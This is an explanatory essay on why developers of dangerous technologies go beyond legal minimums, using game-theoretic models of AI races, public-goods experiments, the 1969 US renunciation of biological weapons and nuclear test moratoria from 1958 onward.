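# Legal-minimum compliance and voluntary restraint among developers of dangerous technologies

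## Why a developer might do more than the law requires

Some technologies, such as nuclear weapons, toxic chemicals, engineered organisms and advanced artificial intelligence (AI), can seriously harm people far beyond those who build and buy them. The laws that govern the states, companies and laboratories developing them vary widely in strength. Some developers must meet numerical limits in a permit, others are bound only by a treaty without inspectors, and those working on a new technology often face no law at all. A developer can obey every rule and still impose large risks on everyone else. Some developers have done more than the rules require, while others have declined to, often arguing that a rival would carry on regardless.

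The *legal floor* is the least that binding law requires of a developer at a given time and place, and it changes. In 1991, British Columbia required its pulp mills to eliminate chlorinated organic compounds, a family of bleaching by-products that includes dioxin, from their discharges by December 2002 (Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton, *Social Licence and Environmental Protection*, 2002). A mill that eliminated them in 1995 was doing more than the law required at the time, but doing so at the deadline was only compliance.

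*Voluntary restraint* means giving up or delaying an activity, or adding safeguards, when the law does not require it. The motive can be anything from conscience to fear of a lawsuit. Restraint is *unilateral* if the actor keeps to it whatever its rivals do, and *conditional* if it holds only when rivals do the same, or only until they fail to. An observer often cannot tell which it is until a rival abandons restraint. *Reciprocity* means answering restraint with restraint and a breach with a breach. An actor may also take a unilateral step in the hope that its rivals will reciprocate, which is the idea behind graduated tension reduction between hostile states.

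### Motives for exceeding the floor

Pollution by companies offers some of the clearest evidence on motives, because permits set numerical limits that can be compared with actual discharges. Gunningham and colleagues studied 14 pulp mills in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and conducted about 70 interviews with managers, regulators, activists and others. They were able to compare discharges with permits for nine North American mills. In 1998–99, those mills released on average 38 percent of the oxygen-depleting waste that their permits allowed, with a range from 18 to 85 percent. Some of this gap exists because mills build larger treatment plants than they need, so that a breakdown does not put them in breach.

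Restraint may also cost little, or even save money. In *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (Regulation, 2003), the economist Thomas Lyon describes a project in which an environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, helped Dow Chemical find cheap ways to reduce toxic emissions at its plant in Midland, Michigan. Emissions fell by 37 percent and Dow saved $5.6 million a year. The group then invited 65 other firms to do the same, and none accepted. Few firms seem to act on the prospect of such savings alone.

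Reputation mattered more to the pulp mills. One mill spent $13 million on odour control that no law required, and complaints fell from more than 300 a year to about 50. Its managers said they wanted to pacify the community. Firms protecting their reputation are more likely to address harms that outsiders can smell, see or read about. The motive is also stronger in some industries than in others. Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan (2005) found in *Motivating Management* that most reputation-sensitive chemical firms went well beyond compliance, while the threat of enforcement influenced small and medium-sized firms far more than large ones.

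A developer may also do more than the law requires because it expects courts to hold it liable later for conduct that is now legal. Lenox (2003) points out in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* that a firm which adopts its industry's standard practices gains evidence of due diligence, even if its record is worse than average. So fear of lawsuits can motivate a developer to adopt standard procedures as well as to reduce harm.

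A developer may do more than the law requires because it hopes to forestall stricter rules. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) found in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* that a greater threat of regulation led firms to cut toxic releases. In the experiments of *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, modest voluntary programmes dissuaded voters, activists and officials from seeking tougher law. Another developer may want stricter rules because they will bind its rivals. The aluminium company Alcoa had cut its greenhouse gas emissions 22.5 percent below their 1990 level when it decided to testify for mandatory climate legislation. It also wanted any allocation of emission permits to take past progress into account. Lyon links the reductions to Alcoa's political aims, and that link seems likely.

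The remaining reason is conviction, but Lenox expects purely altruistic restraint to be rare among firms, because shareholders remove managers who spend money on it or competitors drive the firm out of business. He allows an exception for closely held companies whose owners accept lower returns. His argument depends on pressure from capital markets, so it applies much less to a head of state or a university biologist.

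Cost can limit how far a company goes beyond the law. The paper company Champion spent $330 million on its mill in Canton, North Carolina, and cut its chlorinated emissions far below what the federal rule eventually required. Pulp prices had fallen by then, the mill had much higher capital costs than its competitors, and Champion sold it in 1999. A Canadian firm invested early in chlorine-free bleaching, but customers would not pay the premium it expected. The firm lost money and replaced its managing director. Gunningham and colleagues conclude that investors do not encourage very costly environmental measures that fail to raise profits, unless regulation assures them that competitors must spend the same.

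### The case for refusing

The objection that rivals will not follow can refer to two problems. *Free riding* means enjoying the benefits of others' restraint without sharing the burden. If one chemical company spends heavily to prevent accidents, every company in the industry gains a better reputation, including those that spent nothing. The restraint still does some good, but the company pays more than its share. *Displacement* means that a rival takes up the activity a company abandons, so total risk falls little or not at all. If a company stops making 100 tonnes of a hazardous chemical and a competitor makes 90 more, the first company loses 100 tonnes of business, but total production falls by only ten. If the competitor is also more careless, the world may be worse off.

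In AI the objection usually concerns states. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, quote the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, as saying that a halt by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses this idea as a formula in which a country's security equals its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Safety work slows the growth of capability, so a country that pauses alone loses security for as long as the other continues. Each side therefore cuts safety towards the minimum it can get away with. This conclusion follows from the formula, but the formula counts only relative capability and leaves out the possibility of a catastrophe that ruins both countries.

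How much activity a pause displaces to rivals is an empirical question. The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower gets 81 percent of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader halts, the follower has less and less to copy and needs 12 months to catch up, so a lone pause slows the follower too. However, some domestic rules that lower the leader's own chance of catastrophe raise the global chance while the follower races, because they let it catch up when the systems are most dangerous. These figures come from an illustrative scenario, not from data on actual countries, but they show that displacement can offset only part of the benefit of restraint, or more than all of it.

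### Two developers, two games

A small example distinguishes two situations that people often confuse. Two developers, A and B, each choose whether to restrain themselves or race, without seeing the other's choice. Each gets 3 if both restrain themselves and 1 if both race. If only one restrains itself, it gets 0 and the other gets T. The value of T determines which of the two situations they are in. In each cell of the table, A's payoff comes first.

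| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, T |
| A races | T, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let T be 5. If B restrains itself, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by restraining itself. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining itself. A does better by racing either way, and so does B, so both race and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*. Trust does not solve it, because A does better by racing even if it is certain that B will restrain itself.

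Repetition can help. Suppose the game goes on without end, and each developer restrains itself until the other races once, after which it races forever. Let δ, the discount factor, be the weight that a developer gives to a payoff one round later compared with the same payoff now. Continued restraint is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which sums to 3/(1 − δ). A breach brings 5 at once and 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good when

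3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying through by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5. At 0.5, both courses are worth 6. At 0.8, restraint is worth 15 and a breach 9. At 0.4, restraint is worth 5 and a breach about 5.7. A breach gains the developer 2 today but loses it 2 in every later round, so the developer must care enough about those rounds for restraint to be worthwhile.

The threat of retaliation can sustain restraint only if the contest has no known end. If both sides know which round is the last, each gains by racing in that round, and therefore also in the round before, and so on back to the first. The victim of a breach must also still be able to retaliate, because a developer that expects one successful sprint to settle the contest permanently has no retaliation to fear.

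Now suppose that T is 2. If B restrains itself, A gets 3 by restraining itself and 2 by racing. If B races, A still does better to race, with 1 against 0. The game has become an *assurance game*, in which each side prefers joint restraint but will restrain itself only if it expects the other to. If A puts the chance that B will restrain itself at p, restraint is worth 3p to A on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is at least as good as racing when 3p ≥ 1 + p, that is, when p is at least 0.5. At p = 0.7, restraint brings 2.1 and racing 1.7; at p = 0.3, restraint brings 0.9 and racing 1.3. Two developers who both want restraint can thus end up racing because each suspects the other will. In this game, a credible promise or a visible first step can change the outcome in a single round.

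Writers on AI disagree about which game the leading powers are playing. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* and Gan both assume a prisoner's dilemma. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that it is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. They argue that states would race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every domain, only if it promised a decisive military advantage. But a system that powerful would also give rivals a reason to strike first, would be disastrous if it escaped control, and would put enormous power in very few hands at home. These dangers lower the value of winning the race, so on this argument T in the table is nearer 2 than 5.

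In Roussel and colleagues' model, the answer depends on what states believe. They set the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15 percent and vary how bad each state thinks the catastrophe would be. When two states are nearly level and fear the rival's head start more than the catastrophe, both race. As the perceived cost rises, the situation can turn into a game of trust and eventually into one where both prefer to pause. In another case, which a symmetrical table would not show, the leader pauses out of caution and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. This seems the right way to treat the dispute, because T depends on the rivals' estimates of danger, and new evidence can change those estimates.

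### What verification changes

*Verification* lets others check that promised restraint is real. In the assurance game, it changes p, A's estimate of the probability that the other developer will show restraint. If inspection raises p from 0.3 to 0.9, restraint is worth 2.7 to A and racing is worth 1.9, so A prefers restraint without any threat or penalty.

In the prisoner's dilemma, A profits from cheating when B complies, so verification must come with a response to breaches. Suppose inspectors catch a secret breach in time with probability q, and the other side then races too, so that the cheat receives 1 instead of 5. Cheating is then worth 5 − 4q on average. Compliance is worth 3, so it is at least as good once q reaches 0.5. The response is believable because a developer facing a racing rival does better to race (1) than to wait (0).

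Gan reaches a similar result with different illustrative payoffs, finding that a 32 percent chance of timely detection is enough to deter cheating. But a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time. The scheme also doesn't guarantee cooperation, because mutual racing remains a stable outcome and neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains from the agreement.

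Restraint is harder to sustain when breaches are detected late. In the endless game above, if a breach goes unseen for two rounds, the cheat collects 5 twice, and the minimum discount factor needed to sustain restraint rises from 0.5 to about 0.71. In Gan's model, the time available to respond shrinks during a pause, because computing power keeps growing and a secret programme could move faster each month. With the baseline numbers, an agreement holds until about month 19. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to about month 32.

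### How people behave in the laboratory

The games assume players who care only about their own payoffs. Economists have used *public-goods experiments*, in which members of a group can pay for something that benefits everyone in it, to test how real people act. In *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (2001), Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr put 44 Zurich students into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens to keep or contribute. Every contributed token paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members, so the contributor lost 0.6 while the group as a whole received 1.6. Each student ended with 32 tokens if all four gave everything and 20 if nobody gave. If one student gave nothing while the other three gave everything, that student ended with 44 and the others with 24 each.

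Each student chose a single unconditional contribution and also filled in a table stating how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the others, from 0 to 20. A die then selected one member of each group whose table would count for real money. Students earned about $21 on average. They played only once, so nobody could profit by building a reputation. A purely selfish student should have entered zero for every possible average.

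Thirteen students, about 30 percent, did that. Twenty-two, or half, were *conditional cooperators*, who gave more the more others gave. Another 14 percent matched the others up to about half the tokens and then gave less. The conditional cooperators mostly gave less than the others, and gave more in only 11.9 percent of their entries. FORRT's replication record, *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, lists one replication, in Russia, which found a similar share of conditional cooperators but a different mix of the other types.

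In a larger study, *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) had 140 students fill in the same table and play ten rounds, with new groups each round. They classed 55 percent of the students as conditional cooperators and 23 percent as free riders. Contributions averaged about 8 tokens at the start and fell in all six sessions.

Free riders speed up the decay in contributions, but a group without any would suffer it too if each member gave a little less than they expected from the others. The two economists tested the effect of free riders by simulation. When every simulated player exactly matched what it expected from others, contributions stayed level. When every player followed the same average schedule, 0.956 tokens plus 0.425 for each token the others gave, contributions decayed almost as they did with the real mixture of types. If players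 on this schedule expect others to repeat their last contribution, 8 tokens lead to 4.4, then 2.8, and on down towards 1.7. Real students revised their expectations more slowly, so their contributions fell more gradually.

Punishment can counter free riding. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) found that subjects punished free riders heavily, even when doing so cost them money and brought no material benefit. Fischbacher and Gächter also name communication and well-designed institutions among the things that can sustain cooperation.

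Experiments with students playing for small sums can show that some people match others' contributions even when doing so brings no strategic advantage, and that slightly imperfect matching is enough to undo cooperation. They cannot show what proportion of firms or states would do the same, so they are no basis for inferring that half of all AI companies are conditional cooperators. Firms answer to investors, states answer to voters or generals, and the stakes may be bankruptcy or defeat. The students were anonymous and changed partners every round, whereas developers of dangerous technologies are often few, know one another by name, and can talk, sign agreements and retaliate, which should make restraint easier. But the students also learned exactly what their group had contributed after each round, while a developer may not know what a rival's laboratory is doing.

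### Questions for each case

Actual cases of restraint have no payoff table attached. The historical record can still answer six questions about each of them.

1. What did the law require at that time and place? Without the answer, mere compliance can pass for restraint.
2. What did the developer do beyond it? A halt, a delay, an added safeguard and a promise of any of these are different things.
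3. What did it cost? Giving up a product that no longer sells is poor evidence that a developer would give up a profitable one.
4. How did rivals respond? They may have followed, stood still, or taken over the abandoned work.
5. Who could check? The developer's own word, a customer's audit and an inspector with a right of entry give rivals very different grounds for confidence.
6. How long did the restraint last, and what ended it? Law may have overtaken it, a rival's breach may have released the developer from it, or the developer may have dropped it when the price rose.

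## The United States gives up biological weapons, 1969

In 1969 the United States and the Soviet Union could both legally build and stockpile biological weapons, which are designed to spread disease among people, animals or crops. The main international rule, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, banned the use in war of poisonous gases and "bacteriological methods of warfare", but not their development, production or storage. The United States had proposed and signed the protocol in 1925 but, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*, ratified it only in January 1975. The Soviet Union had ratified it in 1928, on the condition that its obligations depended on what other parties did. The *Russia Biological Overview* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, reports that the Soviet Union treated the protocol as a promise not to use such weapons first and went on developing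 them. Some American officials thought that most nations would regard first use as unlawful in any case.

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would renounce every form of biological warfare, limit its research to defence and dispose of its stocks. He also endorsed the principles of a British draft treaty and promised to send the Geneva Protocol to the Senate. He hoped that other nations would follow, but his commitments were strictly unilateral and did not depend on it. In his written statement, which Mauroni (2014) reprints in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*, Nixon even allowed for "an enemy who does not observe these rational restraints". American intelligence would watch for such an enemy, but the policy would stand regardless. In February 1970 Nixon extended the policy to toxins, the poisons that living organisms produce.

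The formal order, the U.S. State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), made one exception to the renunciation by allowing research into the offensive aspects of biological agents where defence required it. An outsider would find it hard to tell this research from weapons development.

### The policy review

Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, asked for a review of chemical and biological weapons in April 1969, and Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, ordered one in May, the first in more than 15 years. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026) describes the pressure on the government at the time. American forces were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, which Soviet diplomats called "a crime against humanity". About 5,000 scientists signed a petition demanding a policy review and an end to the use of herbicides. The army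 had also tested nerve agent in the open air and dumped chemical weapons at sea. Nixon gave up biological weapons even though nearly all of this pressure concerned chemicals.

The reviewers' doubts about military value help explain why. The President's Science Advisory Committee found that biological weapons acted slowly, worked unreliably in the field and had unpredictable effects. They would be of little use on a battlefield, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter a strategic attack. Other countries might also acquire biological weapons, and the United States, with its large nuclear arsenal, had little reason to encourage a cheaper weapon that many others could build. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had reported in 1964 that even many less developed nations faced few obstacles to acquiring some chemical or biological capability.

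The National Security Council, the president's main forum for military and foreign policy, met on 18 November. In the minutes that Mauroni reprints, General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the stockpile came to "pounds, not tons". Agents and delivery systems cost $7 million a year. Lee DuBridge, the science adviser, said that an attack might take two weeks to produce illness and retaliation with biological weapons another two. Laird said that "BW does not have a deterrent quality", and Wheeler said that the United States would have to answer a biological attack with massive conventional force or nuclear weapons.

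The Joint Chiefs still wanted to keep the weapons. They argued that the programme was cheap, that being unable to respond to an attack would be a catastrophe, and that nobody could easily verify what an enemy had. Closing the plant at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, would also be hard to undo. It could start production within 30 days, but once closed it would need two to three years to reopen. Nixon had four options, from a full arsenal to defensive research alone, and every agency except the Joint Chiefs backed the last. Their chairman, Earle Wheeler, conceded that the chiefs felt less strongly about biological weapons than about chemical ones.

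Nobody at the meeting could say what biological weapons the Soviet Union had. Richard Helms, the CIA director, had planned to open his briefing by admitting that American knowledge of Soviet capabilities and intentions was "very limited". The case for giving up the weapons therefore did not depend on believing that the Soviet Union was doing the same.

The United States treated chemical weapons differently. Laird complained that people who opposed biological warfare tended to oppose chemical warfare too, although chemical weapons were "necessary for deterrence". He wanted the government to stop using a single term for both. Nixon agreed. He renounced only the first use of lethal and incapacitating chemicals and kept the arsenal for retaliation. The military could still use tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Officials who favoured keeping the chemical stockpile argued that destroying it unilaterally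 would give up leverage in arms talks, an argument they did not make for biological weapons.

When Nixon ended the biological programme, it had "finally reached fruition" after 25 years, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology. Large tests on land and at sea had given the army much more confidence that the weapons would work, but the reviewers doubted whether the United States needed them. Nixon also saw a political benefit in the decision. He told the council that public relations were very important and asked for a statement presenting the decision as an example of the right leadership. He was later dismissive of the biological weapons treaty in private and left the renunciation out of his memoirs.

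### Showing that it was real

The United States began destroying its stocks and converting its facilities in July 1971, and newspapers covered the work widely. Officials published more about their chemical and biological research, and the Soviet health minister visited a converted facility at their invitation. Bidgood and Revill call this "demonstrative verification", in which a state shows others that it is keeping its word although no agreement obliges it to.

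The effort may have been hopeless. Sergei Rogov, director of a Moscow institute that studies the United States, later told Western researchers that the Soviet military would not have believed American assurances whatever Washington did to prove them. Some Russian scholars still maintain that American weapons research continued after 1969. Even a visit that confirms one building no longer makes weapons can't rule out production elsewhere. Nixon had also kept defensive research, which left further room for suspicion.

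American agencies also undermined the message. Leitenberg (2014) recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the Federal Bureau of Investigation and the army had been feeding Soviet intelligence false information about weapons research since 1965. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive biological programme. The National Security Council and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the deception ended by mid-year.

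It is unclear whether the deception changed Soviet policy. The Bangor Daily News' *Book Details Soviet Plans for Germ Warfare* (2012) reported on a history by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, which suggested that the false stories may have led to a large expansion of one Soviet weapon. Two years later, Leitenberg told Congress that, judging by interviews with former officials and scientists, the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty on a massive scale. He also said that Soviet Central Committee documents from 1986 to 1992 never mention the deception. Those documents start about 15 years after the decision, so the omission is weak evidence. The interviews are better evidence, though they rely on old memories.

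### A treaty without inspectors

Britain had proposed in 1968 that negotiators deal with biological weapons first, because a ban on them might be easier to reach than one that also covered chemical weapons. The Soviet Union insisted on a single treaty for both. In August 1970 American diplomats saw signs that the Soviet position was changing, and on 30 March 1971 Moscow presented its own draft ban on biological weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical texts that August. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. It prohibits states from developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring, keeping or transferring the weapons.

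Nixon's decision gave the negotiations momentum, but it was not the only reason for the treaty. Both governments cared more about limiting nuclear arms and seem to have used these talks to prepare for that. The treaty also appealed to Washington because, as Kissinger told Nixon in the spring of 1971 in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, it would bind other countries to a policy that the United States had "already adopted unilaterally" in 1969.

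According to the same memorandum, American officials did not ask for inspections because inspectors could be effective only if they were extraordinarily intrusive, "to us as well as to the USSR". The weapons were also of "questionable utility", so every agency accepted a procedure for complaints and investigations under the United Nations as good enough. Kissinger wrote at the time that the British draft had never provided for on-site verification, and the paper that Nixon received before the 1969 meeting says the same. These contemporary documents are more reliable on this point than Leitenberg, who writes that the superpowers removed on-site verification from the draft.

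### The Soviet expansion

The Soviet Union had run a biological weapons programme since 1928. At the end of 1971, while Soviet diplomats were completing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a huge expansion of the programme. The Soviet Union signed the convention a few months later and violated it from the day it took effect.

According to Leitenberg, the Soviet programme had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities. They belonged to the ministries of defence, agriculture and health and to Biopreparat, a new, nominally civilian organisation. Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of the history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, puts the workforce at 65,000. At least seven or eight plants were ready to produce thousands of tons within a year if the leadership expected a major war with the United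 States. Soviet delivery systems could not reach the American mainland outside Alaska, so the likely targets were in Europe and China.

The United States had grounds to suspect a Soviet biological weapons programme long before it had proof. Telegrams in Mauroni's collection show that by the end of 1980 the Carter administration was formally raising with Moscow a suspected biological weapons incident in the city of Sverdlovsk. The decisive evidence came in late October 1989, when the director of a major Soviet laboratory defected to Britain. The American and British governments questioned him, and in March 1990 they jointly asked Moscow to end the programme. Between May 1990 and July 1991 their leaders and diplomats raised it as many as 15 times. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, repeatedly denied that the programme existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it.

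In 1992, under American pressure, President Boris Yeltsin of Russia publicly admitted that an offensive programme had existed and had continued until March of that year. He promised to abolish it and dismiss the officers in charge, but did neither. After more defections, the American and British governments said in September that the work was continuing. Russia then agreed to give them access to its military biological facilities. Talks on arranging the visits began in 1993 and collapsed in 1996, and three military laboratories were still closed to foreigners in 2014. Western aid opened many of the civilian sites, however, and helped convert them to legitimate work. Leitenberg considers it unknown whether, or when, Russia shut down the whole programme.

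### Why the American policy held

When the United States learned of the Soviet cheating, it protested, negotiated for access to the facilities and paid to convert them, but it did not return to biological weapons. On its face, this is a remarkable example of unilateral restraint, since the policy outlasted a violation that involved tens of thousands of people over many years.

The Soviet program tested American restraint less severely than the dates suggest. For most of the 1970s Washington did not know there was anything to respond to. It had suspicions in the 1980s, but got detailed inside knowledge only as the Soviet Union was starting to break up and the military threat was receding. American restraint was also voluntary for only a little over five years, because from March 1975 the convention prohibited what Nixon had given up. After that the United States was complying with a treaty,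 although its negotiators had planned to ask for a standard withdrawal clause that would let it leave lawfully.

The weapons' low value to the United States explains more of the decision. Chemical weapons are a useful comparison because in 1969 President Richard Nixon faced the Soviet Union with both kinds, and no treaty banned possessing either. He gave up biological weapons, which his advisers thought added little to deterrence, and kept chemical weapons, which they thought the country needed. In the 1980s, President Ronald Reagan persuaded Congress to restart chemical weapons production, while the biological programme stayed closed. This later contrast is weaker evidence because by then a treaty banned biological weapons, and none yet banned making chemical ones.

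The Soviet Union also had a large nuclear arsenal, yet it built the biggest biological weapons programme in history. Leitenberg attributes that programme's survival to a small group of senior scientists, a directorate of the general staff and officials who ran the defence industry. The American programme had no defenders as determined. Its strongest supporters, the Joint Chiefs, cared more about chemical weapons. How much a weapon is worth to a government thus depends partly on who inside the government wants it. This may also be why Bidgood and Revill, comparing this case with two nuclear ones, suggest that unilateral steps are easier once weapons development has levelled off.

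American officials in 1969 judged that matching a Soviet biological arsenal would add little to the protection nuclear weapons already gave them, so they preferred restraint whatever Moscow did. In both of the games described earlier, by contrast, a developer does better to race if its rival races. A country that prefers restraint regardless has no reason to resume its programme when it catches a rival cheating. It also has little reason to insist on inspections. Without them, the Soviet programme ran for 14 years after the convention took effect before a defector gave Washington an inside account.

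## Nuclear test moratoria from 1958 to 2026

The United States gave up biological weapons because it thought it could do without them, but neither superpower thought it could do without nuclear weapons. A country that stops nuclear testing also gives up the surest way to learn whether a new warhead works. Governments have nevertheless declared *moratoria*, halts that are usually temporary and reversible, in three periods. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped together from 1958 to 1961. The Soviet Union stopped alone from 1985 to 1987. Every country known to have tested eventually joined the halts that began in 1991 and 1992. North Korea has since renounced its moratorium, but no country has openly tested since 2017.

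Legal limits on nuclear testing tightened during this period but never amounted to a complete ban. In 1958 no treaty restricted nuclear tests. A 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space but left underground tests lawful. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons (equivalent to 150,000 tonnes of TNT), but that treaty took effect only in December 1990. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would ban all nuclear explosions but still has not entered into force.

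### The first halt, 1958–61

Five countries began negotiating an end to nuclear tests in May 1955 and soon quarrelled over inspections. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the Soviet Union feared that inspectors would discover how much it had exaggerated its number of deliverable weapons. In August 1958, after an exchange of letters between their leaders, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to negotiate a suspension. The talks opened in Geneva that October, according to Time's chronology. The three countries stopped testing that autumn without a treaty or an agreed way to check on one another.

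From the beginning of the moratorium, weapons laboratories and their allies pressed for a return to testing. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford 2003) attributes the end of the moratorium to such pressure on both sides of the Cold War. France never joined the moratorium and conducted a test in April 1961. By that summer, the Geneva talks had stalled because Moscow wanted a veto over any inspection, and American officials worried that the Soviet Union was already testing in secret. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records this suspicion but no proof.

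On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it did so two days later. President John F. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed a ban on atmospheric tests. On 5 September, after three Soviet explosions, Kennedy ordered underground testing to resume, and the first American test followed on 15 September. Realtime 1960s' *U.S. Resumes Atomic Testing with Underground Blast in Nevada* quotes Kennedy's complaint that Moscow had acted "without warning but after a great deal of preparation". In October the Soviet Union set off a bomb with an estimated yield of 50 megatons.

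Soviet preparations for the tests probably did more lasting damage than the tests themselves. A large test series takes months to organise, so the Soviet Union must have begun preparing while it still observed the halt. The United States learned of the breach at once and retaliated within about two weeks, but the Soviet Union still had the advantage of having prepared first. Many officials in Ronald Reagan's administration remembered this more than twenty years later. Jack Matlock, Reagan's ambassador to Moscow, wrote that they were determined "never to be taken in again".

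### Gorbachev stops alone, 1985–87

Less than five months after becoming leader of the Soviet Union, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the country would stop all nuclear tests from 6 August 1985. The halt would last until 1 January 1986, and longer if the United States also stopped testing. Bidgood and Revill count more than 20 American tests in the 19 months after the halt began.

Gorbachev presented the Soviet test halt as conditional, but he was slow to enforce the condition. In March 1986 he warned that the Soviet Union would resume testing if the United States tested after the end of that month, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Rejects Soviet Talks on Test Ban* reported. But he extended the halt in May, in August and again the following January, and let it lapse only after an American test in February 1987. The United States could therefore keep testing for a year and a half without prompting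 Soviet tests, which gave it little reason to stop.

Reagan's government refused to join the Soviet test halt partly because the two countries' weapons programmes were at different stages. The United States had begun a large nuclear modernisation in 1981, with a revived bomber, a new land-based missile and nuclear cruise missiles for submarines. The Soviet modernisation had started in the late 1970s and had slowed by 1985. Some American officials also believed that Moscow had carried out an unusually large number of tests just before the halt. Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had "finished their tests" and that a mutual halt would prevent the United States from catching up.

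A test moratorium can bind two countries equally and still favour the one whose programme is further along. Suppose, hypothetically, that each country needs ten tests to complete a new generation of warheads, and that the Soviet Union has carried out nine and the United States two. A joint halt would leave the Soviet Union one test short of completion and the United States eight short. The United States would then have good reason to refuse the halt even if it fully trusted the Soviet Union to comply.

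Reagan overstated the point. The Soviet Union evidently had more to learn from testing, since it resumed in 1987 and continued until 1990. But it was giving up less than the United States would have, and that was enough to make the offer unattractive.

Missile defence added to the imbalance. Reagan had refused to trade away the Strategic Defense Initiative, his programme to develop defences against nuclear missiles, and some officials thought the moratorium was meant to obstruct it. They may have been partly right, since a Soviet paper prepared for the 1986 Reykjavik summit described how limits on testing could constrain American work on directed-energy weapons and other space-based systems.

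American officials also objected that nobody could verify the halt. On 5 December 1985, Gorbachev wrote that American inspectors would be welcome to resolve questions about cheating if the United States joined. Time reported that Reagan replied by proposing talks between experts. Yet a directive of 23 December concluded that as long as the United States and its allies relied on nuclear weapons, "we will have to conduct nuclear tests". Better verification would not have changed that conclusion, so verification seems to have been a real but secondary worry. In August 1986 a State Department spokesman again rejected a moratorium as contrary to American security interests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1*.

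The way Gorbachev announced the moratorium made things worse. He wrote to Reagan privately on 28 July and went public the next day, which Matlock called typical Soviet procedure when Moscow expected no agreement. A White House memorandum called it a "grandstand call". To get ahead of Gorbachev's public statement, the Americans hurried out an invitation for Soviet experts to measure a test in Nevada, which Moscow dismissed as a distraction. A year later, the American government's foreign media analysts still thought that Gorbachev was mainly addressing Reagan's critics in Western Europe and the United States (FBIS 1986).

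The two countries did cooperate later, on terms closer to Reagan's. Experts from both met six times in Geneva between July 1986 and July 1987, and formal negotiations followed. In January 1988 they visited each other's test sites, and later that year the two countries held the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's site. This helped rescue the 150-kiloton treaty, which had spent years in the U.S. Senate amid arguments over Soviet cheating, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*. Both countries ratified it in 1990, along with a companion treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions.

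Bidgood and Revill think Gorbachev's halt helped revive discussion of test limits, and they cite scholars who believe his persistence reduced Western distrust. That is plausible, but Reagan had proposed visits to test sites in September 1984, before Gorbachev took office, and the visits took place only after Soviet testing had resumed. The halt was at most one of several causes, and it did not stop any American tests.

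### Why the third halt lasted

In October 1991 Gorbachev announced another one-year halt as part of his response to American withdrawals of tactical nuclear weapons. The United States last tested in September 1992. Russia and the United States kept to their halts while China and France continued testing until 1996, so neither required every nuclear power to stop first. India and Pakistan tested in 1998 and declared their own moratoria soon afterwards. North Korea has tested six times, most recently in 2017. It announced a moratorium in 2018, but Kim Jong Un declared around the end of 2019 that the country was no longer bound by it.

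The moratoria were meant to last until a treaty replaced them. Negotiators in Geneva needed consensus on the comprehensive test ban and failed to reach it in August 1996, so the treaty's supporters took the text to the United Nations General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September (IPPNW, *30 years later*, 2026). But the treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named countries have ratified it. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira (2026), in *Nuclear Testing*, list nine that have not done so. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed without ratifying, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Ratification by a 179th country, reported in Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), therefore did not bring the ban into effect.

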